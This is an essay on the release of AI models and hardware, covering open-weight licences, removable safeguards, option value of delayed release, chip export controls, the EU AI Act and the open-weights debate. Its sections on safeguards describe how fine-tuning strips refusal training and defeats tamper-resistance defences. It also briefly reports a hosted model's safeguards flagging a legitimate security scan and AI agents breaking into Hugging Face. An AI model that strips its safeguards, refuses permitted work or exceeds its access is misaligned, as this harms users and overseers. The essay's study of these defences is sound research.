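Published code and weights don't depend on the maker in this way, so a maker that wants them back has to rely on the law. An open licence gives everyone permission to use, change and share the work. If the maker publishes the next version on stricter terms, people can keep using the old version on the old terms.

*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) compares the terms for withdrawing permission in common licences. The MIT and BSD licences have none. Under the Apache licence, users lose their patent rights if they sue someone for patent infringement over the software. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which covers ArduPilot, ends a user's permission if the user breaks its terms, but allows time to fix the breach. None of these licences lets the maker withdraw permission because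 the work turned out to be dangerous. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licence, holds that software isn't free if its developer can do this.

In April 2024, Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2 under the Apache licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model and posted copies elsewhere, and Microsoft could not legally stop them from using it.

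Gagnon and colleagues propose a new family of licences, marked with an M for "modifiable". These would let the maker of a work require all users to move to a newer version, forbid a particular use, or withdraw the work completely. The maker would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. In their hypothetical example, a company publishes a model that analyses people's movements to prevent workplace accidents, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The company bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to stop.

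They accept that some companies would avoid building on a model they might have to remove later, and that withdrawal notices probably wouldn't reach every user. A more serious weakness is that the people who comply would mostly be harmless. A hospital's lawyers would insist that it delete a withdrawn model, but a fraudster would keep using it. A modifiable licence would work best against misuse by established companies, such as the surveillance in the example, because those companies can be sued.

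### Safeguards that outsiders can remove

A developer that can't take weights back can try to build in safeguards that last, but most of the usual ones are easy to remove. Some hosted models have a separate program that checks requests and answers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without the checker. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place, so a fairly small amount of further training can undo it, as it did in OpenAI's worsened copy of gpt-oss.

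Researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning fails to restore a dangerous ability, but it is easy to overestimate how well this works. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two such defences and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat them. Designers can test only a few of the attacks that a defence must survive over many years.

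Keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is probably more promising. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

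The researchers then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were trained on, and a determined group could use more. The models were also small, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, which is one reason it made sense to give the worsened copy a web browser.

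Pretraining data filters also miss some dangerous material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that a filter lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance score.

Two other methods from 2025 try to get similar protection without perfect filtering. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate that model's outputs. The copy learned the wanted behaviour but little of the suppressed ability. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing.

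Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, steered a model's knowledge of biology into a chosen set of weights during training and then deleted those weights. To restore the knowledge, an attacker needed seven times as many steps as with an earlier method that suppressed it after training. But the model had only about 254 million weights, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for one a thousand times larger.

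Better tests are making such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tuned the attacks to each model as a real attacker would.

Filtering training data suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised documents that most users never need, though removing them makes a model less useful to some biologists. It works much less well for computer security, since a model that writes good code has already learned most of what it needs to attack code. It would also do little to prevent uses that nobody has foreseen, because the developer has to know what to remove.

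### The value of waiting

A developer that can't undo a release can still delay it and use the time to learn. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value." In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea for the decision whether to build on wild land, which people can do later but can't easily reverse.

Suppose a company has a model whose weights would bring the world 20 units of benefit if published. With probability p, people will find a seriously harmful use, which would do 100 units of harm. The company can publish now, or it can offer hosted access for a few months first. This trial would lose 3 units of benefit through delay, but it would reveal 60% of serious harms. If it reveals one, the company keeps the weights private and forgoes the remaining 17 units. If it doesn't, the company publishes.

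```
publish now:   20 − 100p

trial first:   17 − (0.6p × 17) − (0.4p × 100)
             = 17 − 50.2p
```

In the second formula, 0.6p is the chance that there is a harm and the trial reveals it, and 0.4p is the chance that there is one and the trial misses it. The trial is better when

```
17 − 50.2p > 20 − 100p
     49.8p > 3
         p > 0.06
```

So the trial is worthwhile if the chance of serious harm is above about 6%. Suppose the chance is 10% and there are 100 such models. Publishing them all without trials yields a total value of 1,000, which is 90 × 20 for the harmless models minus 10 × 80 for the harmful ones. With trials, the 90 harmless models are worth 17 each. The company catches 6 of the harmful models, which end up worth nothing, and publishes the other 4 at a loss of 83 each, for a total of 1,198. If the chance of harm is only 2%, publishing without a trial is better, with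 an average value of 18 per model compared with 16.

The result depends heavily on the share of harms the trial reveals. If that share is r, running the trial is better than publishing at once when p is above 3 ÷ (83 × r). The company can also choose never to publish, which is worth 0 and becomes the best choice when harm is likely enough.

| Share of harms the trial reveals | Publish now if the chance of harm is | Run the trial if it is | Never publish if it is |
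|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 4% | 4% to 67% | above 67% |
| 60% | below 6% | 6% to 34% | above 34% |
| 30% | below 12% | 12% to 23% | above 23% |
| 15% | below 20% | never | above 20% |

In this example, a trial that reveals less than about 18% of harms is never worth running, so the company should decide based on what it already knows.

The example assumes that the company gets nothing from a model it decides not to publish, but in practice it could keep the model hosted. If hosting were worth 10, the trial would be worthwhile from about 5.4% instead of 6%. The 100 should also include only the harm that publishing would add, which is smaller if a rival is about to publish something similar.

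All of this depends on the release being hard to reverse. If the company could recall the weights as soon as a harm appeared, it could publish them at once and learn from what happened, without running a trial first.

The share of harms that a trial reveals is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI monitored GPT-2 for nine months and still couldn't say how much misuse it had missed. A hosted trial is good at revealing what large numbers of ordinary users do, including good uses nobody had planned, but much worse at revealing what people would do with the weights. If OpenAI had put CLIP through a hosted trial that returned only scores, it might have waited months without seeing anyone use it to make art.

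## What regulators can control

A company can test its own model before publishing the weights, but a regulator has to write one rule for thousands of products, many of which don't exist yet. The regulator also usually knows less than the makers about how people will use them. It therefore bases the rule on something it can check: how powerful the product is, what use the maker markets it for, or who is buying it.

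### Japan and the PlayStation 2

A performance threshold is a technical limit, such as computing speed, above which export or safety rules apply to a product. Such limits can apply even to toys. In 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2, the first game console to fall under the country's export law, according to DVD Review's *Does the Cold War loom again as Japan restricts export*. Its main processor could do 6.2 billion calculations a second, which Sony had compared to a supercomputer, according to the website Make Tech Easier.

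Exporters needed a permit for controlled goods worth more than 50,000 yen. A PlayStation 2 cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad without a permit, but not two. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

Accounts of the ministry's reasons conflict. An undated report in the trade publication Game Developer mentions only the console's encryption. Most newspapers wrote about missiles because the console could process images quickly, as some guidance systems must. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) describes controls over encryption in early March and further controls over weapons in April. But a ministry official told Reuters that the government had imposed the controls in March. Sony said it had known about them since the console's launch on 4 March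 (Chang, 2000, *Sony*).

The two reasons are compatible. Make Tech Easier cites an Australian news report from that April, which listed the graphics hardware and the memory card's encryption as separate concerns. The controls covered the 8-megabyte memory card, which could hardly have guided a missile but used strong encryption to prevent piracy. The ministry probably had both reasons from the start, and the press found out only in April. The missile explanation is less well documented, since the news agency Kyodo attributed it to industry sources and Sony declined to comment.

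News of Japan's export controls on the PlayStation2 broke on Sunday 16 April 2000, and by Tuesday the ministry was simplifying the procedure. The controls had then been in force for about six weeks. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." Make Tech Easier reports that in May Sony had permission to export the console, but that restrictions remained for Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Sony described the episode as little more than extra paperwork.

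The controls don't seem to have stopped any weapon. In December 2000, a leaked US intelligence report suggested that Iraq had imported 4,000 PlayStation 2s to build military computers. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that sanctions on Iraq covered computers but not game consoles. According to *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations* (Dunne, 2000), investigators looked into a group supposedly buying consoles for Iraq from toy shops in Detroit. They found that it had bought 1,400 of the older, weaker PlayStation, but couldn't confirm that any had reached Iraq. Japan's permits would have made no difference in Detroit, because the consoles were already in the shops. The defence and gaming experts in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations* (Huffman, 2000) doubted that the PlayStation 2 would be a major asset to Iraq's military.

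A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary products as technology improves, so regulators have to keep raising it. In April 2001 the US government revised its controls on microprocessors and graphics accelerators "to reflect rapid technological advances" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items*, 2001). Less than a year later it raised one of its limits for computers from 6,500 to 28,000 million theoretical operations a second (Federal Register, 2002).

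### How a gaming card crossed the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most US export controls on civilian technology. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China that exchanged data slowly enough to stay legal. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange condition and introduced two measures, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains:

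```
rating  = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number
density = rating ÷ chip area in square millimetres
```

If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its rating is the highest result among them. A chip designed or marketed for data centres needs a full licence for China if its rating is at least 4,800, or if its rating is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one fast chip with several smaller ones that are just as advanced.

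The rule is gentler on chips for other purposes. Below 4,800 they are free of these controls. Above it, the exporter has to notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. These are approximate ratings, calculated from the makers' published speeds:

| Product | Trillions of operations a second | Bits | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 (2000) | 0.0062 | 32 | 0.2 |
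| GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet | 1.6 | 32 | 51 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, in the $249 kit | 33 | 8 | 260 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 8 | 5,300 |
| H100, for data centres | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 |

The RTX 4090 was about 10% over the limit. BIS had tried to spare gamers. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced an exemption for consumer chips and a notification requirement for only "a small number of high-end gaming chips". Nvidia nevertheless removed the RTX 4090 from its Chinese website. In December 2023 the company introduced a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, rated just under the limit of 4,800.

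### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Meanwhile, Chinese workshops were making the original card more useful for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers removed the processor and memory chips and soldered them onto a smaller circuit board with a slimmer fan. A gaming card can take up four slots in a computer, but the rebuilt card took up two, so one server could hold four or more cards. The workshops sold the leftover boards and coolers, some for less than $50.

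The rebuilt card did the same computations as before, but rebuilding it changed its legal status. Nvidia would have needed a full licence to sell that chip to China on a server board. BIS's rule also covered Nvidia's L40, a server card based on the same chip design. The test of what a maker designs or markets a chip for therefore constrained Nvidia, but not a workshop that already had the cards.

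Tom's Hardware reported that the first workshop had received its cards before the restrictions took effect, so its work is weak evidence of smuggling. Later conversions of the RTX 5090 are stronger evidence, since that card exceeded the limit from the day it went on sale. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video in which robotic arms and automated soldering machines rebuild full-power cards from well-stocked shelves. In October 2026, Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* reported an estimate that such factories convert thousands of cards a day, but the estimate rests on leaked footage.

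Gaming cards have become more expensive for ordinary buyers. After the 2023 rule, the RTX 4090 sold for more than $2,700 in China, and the older RTX 3090 sold for 40% more than its original price. By September 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 in American shops cost over $5,000, up from $1,999 at launch, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). The controls can't explain all of the increase, because demand for AI hardware has risen everywhere, but they may have added to it by making gaming cards the best chips that many Chinese buyers could get.

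### Why the limit misses small computers

In *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, Shilov (2026) observes that AI accelerators are export-controlled, while hardware that can run models locally is not. The Jetson's rating is about a twentieth of the limit for gaming cards, but more than a thousand times the PlayStation 2's.

The gap exists because BIS chose its threshold with training in mind. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 trillion trillion operations, which would take a single Jetson more than 36,000 years at its full theoretical speed. A drone only has to run a small network that someone else has trained. The object detector YOLOv3 needs about 39 billion operations to process a small picture. At 45 pictures a second, that is 1.8 trillion operations a second, or about 5% of the Jetson's theoretical speed.

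BIS couldn't fix this by lowering the threshold. Apple rates the AI circuits in some recent iPhones at 35 trillion operations a second, which at eight bits gives a rating of 280, slightly above the Jetson's. A limit low enough to cover the $249 Jetson would also cover these phones and nearly every gaming card. It would not help with the Kinect, the phone gyroscope or ArduPilot, because the danger of a sensor or an autopilot depends little on computing speed.

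A performance threshold suits uses that need a lot of computing, such as training large models. The maker can calculate a chip's rating before selling it, and nobody has to guess at a buyer's intentions. BIS never meant these limits to keep detectors out of drones, so the Jetson is poor evidence that they failed, but a government worried about small autonomous weapons needs a different rule.

### The maker's stated purpose

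The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on a system's purpose. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documents, advertising and public statements. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider can't escape responsibility just by writing "for entertainment only" in the manual, because its sales material also counts and it has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

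This duty mainly concerns high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications or identify people remotely by their faces. Their providers must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what they learn after the sale. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone most of the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, until December 2027 or later.

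The Act also places the provider's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that put something like I-XRAY on the European market would have to meet those duties, but Meta, which supplied only the camera, would not. The rule does less about people acting privately, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional users from the duties it places on a system's users. The rule also doesn't apply to purely military systems, so it would not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

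Regulation may delay some products for ordinary users or keep them from being released at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main dispute there was over data protection. A defender of the EU AI Act could answer that its heaviest duties don't apply to most AI systems, because most are not high-risk.

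### General-purpose models in the AI Act

A stated purpose is of little use for general-purpose models, so the Act places separate duties on their providers. These include writing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and summarizing its training data.

The providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test their models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training operations is

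```
operations = 6 × weights × training tokens
```

Training Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's limit of 10²⁵. A model with 27 billion weights, small enough to run on a gaming card, would reach the limit only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, four times as many as Llama. So the EU has returned to a performance threshold for general-purpose models, and it similarly fails to catch small ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk.

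A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation duties if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong against a hosted model, but once the weights are published, the Commission can act only against the provider and its official download.

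The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects on matters such as public health and safety. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers lists four risks they should always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. People had already predicted all four, and testing for them would not have revealed that CLIP could steer an image generator.

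### Paying for foreseeable misuse

Liability rules apply after harm has occurred. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. The old directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly includes software, whether installed or used over the internet, so it covers hosted AI models.

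An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it.

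The AirTag is a good test of the directive, though the cases so far are American and tags already sold won't be covered. A stalking victim in the EU could argue that a tracker with an inadequate warning was defective, because people had used earlier trackers for stalking. If a defect and a criminal both contributed to the damage, the criminal's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. But the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically certified, and a court might find that the tracker's safeguards were good enough.

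Makers have some defences. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. This is hard to prove, since it isn't enough that the maker's own staff were unaware of the defect. The test resembles the distinction between an unforeseen and an unforeseeable use. A company that substantially modifies a product and sells the result becomes liable as its manufacturer.

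Publishers of free software are exempt only if they develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives its program away in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial, while volunteers who post code in a public repository are generally exempt. If a drone company builds ArduPilot into a product it sells, a person injured by a bug can claim compensation from the company but not from the volunteers.

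The position of a company that publishes weights for free is less clear. It may be using the model to attract customers to its paid service, and a court would have to decide whether that makes the release commercial. If the licence forbids certain uses, it may also not count as free and open-source.

Liability could make ordinary products more expensive or more locked down. A maker has more reason to restrict an interface if it might have to pay for what strangers connect to it, and it earns nothing extra when roboticists find a good use for its camera. Defenders of the directive can reply that it requires a defect as well as an injury, and that someone has to bear the cost when a defective product hurts people. Without the directive, victims would bear that cost more often.

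### What a seller has to know

An end-use control restricts a sale because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do, regardless of the product. It can leave good uses unrestricted. CSET gives an example from the 2023 chip rules, which combine a performance threshold with a check on the buyer. BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably grant one if the buyer were a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

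Such controls often depend on what the seller knows. Under US export rules, being aware that something is highly probable also counts as knowing it, and the government can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate refusal to look at the facts. CSET notes that a company is assumed to know whatever any one of its employees knows. A seller therefore can't ignore warning signs such as a bakery ordering fifty drone computers or a buyer giving a freight company as the final address.

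Resale weakens controls on buyers, because each seller knows only the next buyer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shop independently turns away 90% of buyers for a banned weapons programme. A buyer who tries 20 shops still has an 88% chance of finding at least one that will sell (1 − 0.9²⁰). Nvidia doesn't sell Jetson modules in Russia, yet they have turned up in Russian weapons. Controls on buyers also do nothing about AirTag stalkers, who look like any other customer.

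The same happens with much more expensive equipment. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026) reports that in 2026 US prosecutors accused the head of a California technology company of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. The allegations also involve gaming cards. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (GamersNexus, 2025) interviews people for whom this trade was ordinary business in China, including middlemen who connect suppliers with buyers and repair shops that salvage parts from broken cards.

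In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. The sales show that buyers can get around the ban, but the markup is also the best argument that defenders of export controls have. A control that makes large-scale training five times as expensive may be worth having, whereas the same markup on a $249 Jetson would hardly matter to a weapons manufacturer.

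### Chips for rent

CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from cloud providers in other countries. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using computers remotely to get around the existing restrictions.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total rating above 12 million, roughly that of 760 H100s. Operators must combine the totals for linked data centres that work as one. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence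 or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also applies to later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve European hospitals and then wants to rent most of them to a Chinese AI company. It would need a licence, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Few rules still cover a component this far after its sale. Such a rule is more practical for data centres than for gaming cards because a thousand linked chips are hard to hide and the operator deals with its customers continuously, as the host of a model does. A customer could still rent the chips through a front company.

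The remote-access limit should barely affect small users. A start-up renting 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommended for running Kimi K3, would use less than a tenth of the allowance, though other restricted customers of the same data centre might use up the rest. The rule affects buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand more, because it also requires licences for advanced chips going to these countries, except for companies with US headquarters. This requirement responds to concerns about smuggling, but it may also delay buyers who are not involved in smuggling, such as a Brazilian university.

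### Export rules for models

BIS has also tried to control access to models directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, even one inside the United States, use two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Lawfare).

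The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. The order's defenders could credit it with the additional safeguards, but all of Anthropic's customers for these models lost access while it was in force, including the Americans it wasn't aimed at.

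The legal basis was also uncertain. A Harvard Law Review essay examines whether a company exports anything when a model answers a question from a person abroad. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that the same reasoning could apply to many other companies that offer AI through the cloud.

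Open weights are harder still to control. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than those on physical goods. In January 2025 BIS introduced a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it excluded models whose weights were already public, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. In May 2025 the government announced it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished the control on weights.

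Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because a government that limits access to large clusters can make it harder to train the next Kimi or to run the current one for many users. But those limits can't stop someone from running a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card they already own.

A government could also act before publication by requiring a licence to publish the weights of very capable models. In the United States, such a rule would face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Licensing would burden everyone who uses open models for privacy, research or defence, such as the Hugging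 Face team that turned to GLM 5.2 when commercial models refused to help.

In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the US government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). China's position is less settled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "controllability", and that Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models. As long as they do, an American ban on publishing weights would stop American releases but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available to anyone with enough chips.

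## Three rules for deciding on a release

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such decisions are hard for companies and regulators. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission that studied the motor car in its early years and thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

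Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's uses are hard to foresee and its release is hard to undo. Its severity varies a great deal. It was mild for AirTags, because charities knew how stalkers would use them and Apple could still shorten the tags' timer weeks after launch. Published weights are at the other extreme, because even a government can't recall them.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct, and continuing to look for mistakes. His advice favours hosted access, but a developer can't use it to decide when the benefits of publication outweigh the loss of control. In the debate over open weights, people have defended roughly three rules for deciding this. A developer can release its component unless someone shows a specific serious harm, which means accepting ignorance at first and dealing with the effects later. It can withhold the component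 until it has shown that releasing it is safe, which preserves control but loses the knowledge that comes from wide use. Or it can release the component in steps and try to learn enough while it can still stop.

### Release unless someone shows a serious harm

In July 2026, while officials in Washington were debating what to do about open-weight models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that restricting them could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few closed providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had just signed an open letter defending such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it, as Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out. The case for openness runs roughly like this:

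1. People will find many good uses for a general component, and its maker can't list most of them beforehand.
2. Owning a copy makes people independent of the maker, and it keeps a few companies from controlling an important technology.
3. Defenders can use the component too, so openness improves security over time.
4. Anyone can imagine a harm. An objector should have to name an attacker, a method and the harm that this release would add.

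Therefore, a developer should release a component unless someone shows that doing so would add a specific serious harm.

CLIP and graphics cards support the claim that good uses are hard to list in advance, but so are harmful ones. Defenders of openness can fairly argue that a camera's unknown uses are probably good on balance, since very few products lead to serious harm. That argument is weak for a model that is unusually good at breaking into software, because people should compare such a model with other hacking tools rather than with products in general.

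According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives independence mainly to organisations with dozens of AI chips, and everyone else still has to rent it. But renters of an open model can choose among several hosts, and no host can stop the others from offering it. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights.

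Hosted models also refuse some legitimate work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program for security flaws.

An earlier letter from the same company, *when guardrails go wrong*, argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Supporters often compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose users find and fix its flaws. The comparison is imperfect because a flaw in Linux mostly threatens Linux users, who can all install the same fix, while a model that attacks software threatens people who have never used it and may take months to update their own systems. Supporters can answer that attackers will get such a model anyway, and that small organisations shut out of closed models will then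 be defenceless. This answer is strong when a similar model is about to appear, but it weakens the further ahead the new model is.

Developers can look for evidence of harm before they make a model's weights public. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI measured what a copy that it had deliberately made more dangerous could do. Such tests answer critics of the burden of proof, who say that the evidence will come too late, but only for harms that somebody has thought of, and under this rule the public bears the risk of the others.

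Huang has a commercial interest in the outcome because, as The Straits Times notes, cheaper models could shift more of the industry's revenue to hardware, which Nvidia sells. Companies with closed models have the opposite interest. Lawfare relays a claim from an unnamed source, whom Axios called close to the Trump administration, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. These motives are good reasons to check each side's evidence, but they don't refute either side's arguments.

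### Withhold until the developer shows safety

Hardly anyone would apply this rule to every product. Anthropic came close to it for one model in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed considering a speed limit on AI systems that help develop their successors. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The general argument for caution is:

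1. Some components could help a few people do enormous damage.
2. A developer can end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't take back published weights.
3. Tests miss dangerous uses, so a lack of evidence of harm is poor evidence of safety.
4. The developer knows its model best and profits from releasing it, so it should have to produce the evidence.

Therefore, a developer should withhold a component until it has shown that releasing it is safe.

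The word "could" is too broad, because almost anything could contribute to a disaster, as the alarm over PlayStation 2 missiles illustrates. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against all risks forbids every option, including doing nothing, because delay also harms people. The best reply is to apply the rule only where the possible harm is catastrophic and tests have found a relevant ability. Anthropic did something like this when it restricted Mythos Preview while continuing to sell its other models.

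A delay achieves little if a rival publishes an equally good model the next day. Keeping weights private doesn't remove all danger either. According to *Media Monitor*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own. Supporters of caution can reply that even a temporary lead is useful. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 20 weeks before a comparable model was available to download, and defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities. Those flaws also have to be fixed, but the software's owners need to know about them first.

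If the cautious rule's demand for proof were taken literally, no model could be released, because no test can rule out every harmful use. A developer can instead set a limit for each known danger and show that its model is safely below it, but the rule then also misses uses that nobody has imagined.

The demand also favours rich companies, since few universities could afford a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. A sensible version would accept cheaper tests for small models. It would also need outside testers, because the developer profits from a release and so is most tempted to find it safe.

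### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), ended the 20-week lead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

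Anthropic's team published its analysis on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model's lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, while accepting that defenders could benefit too. These are the main scores, as relayed by Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
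|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, in 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

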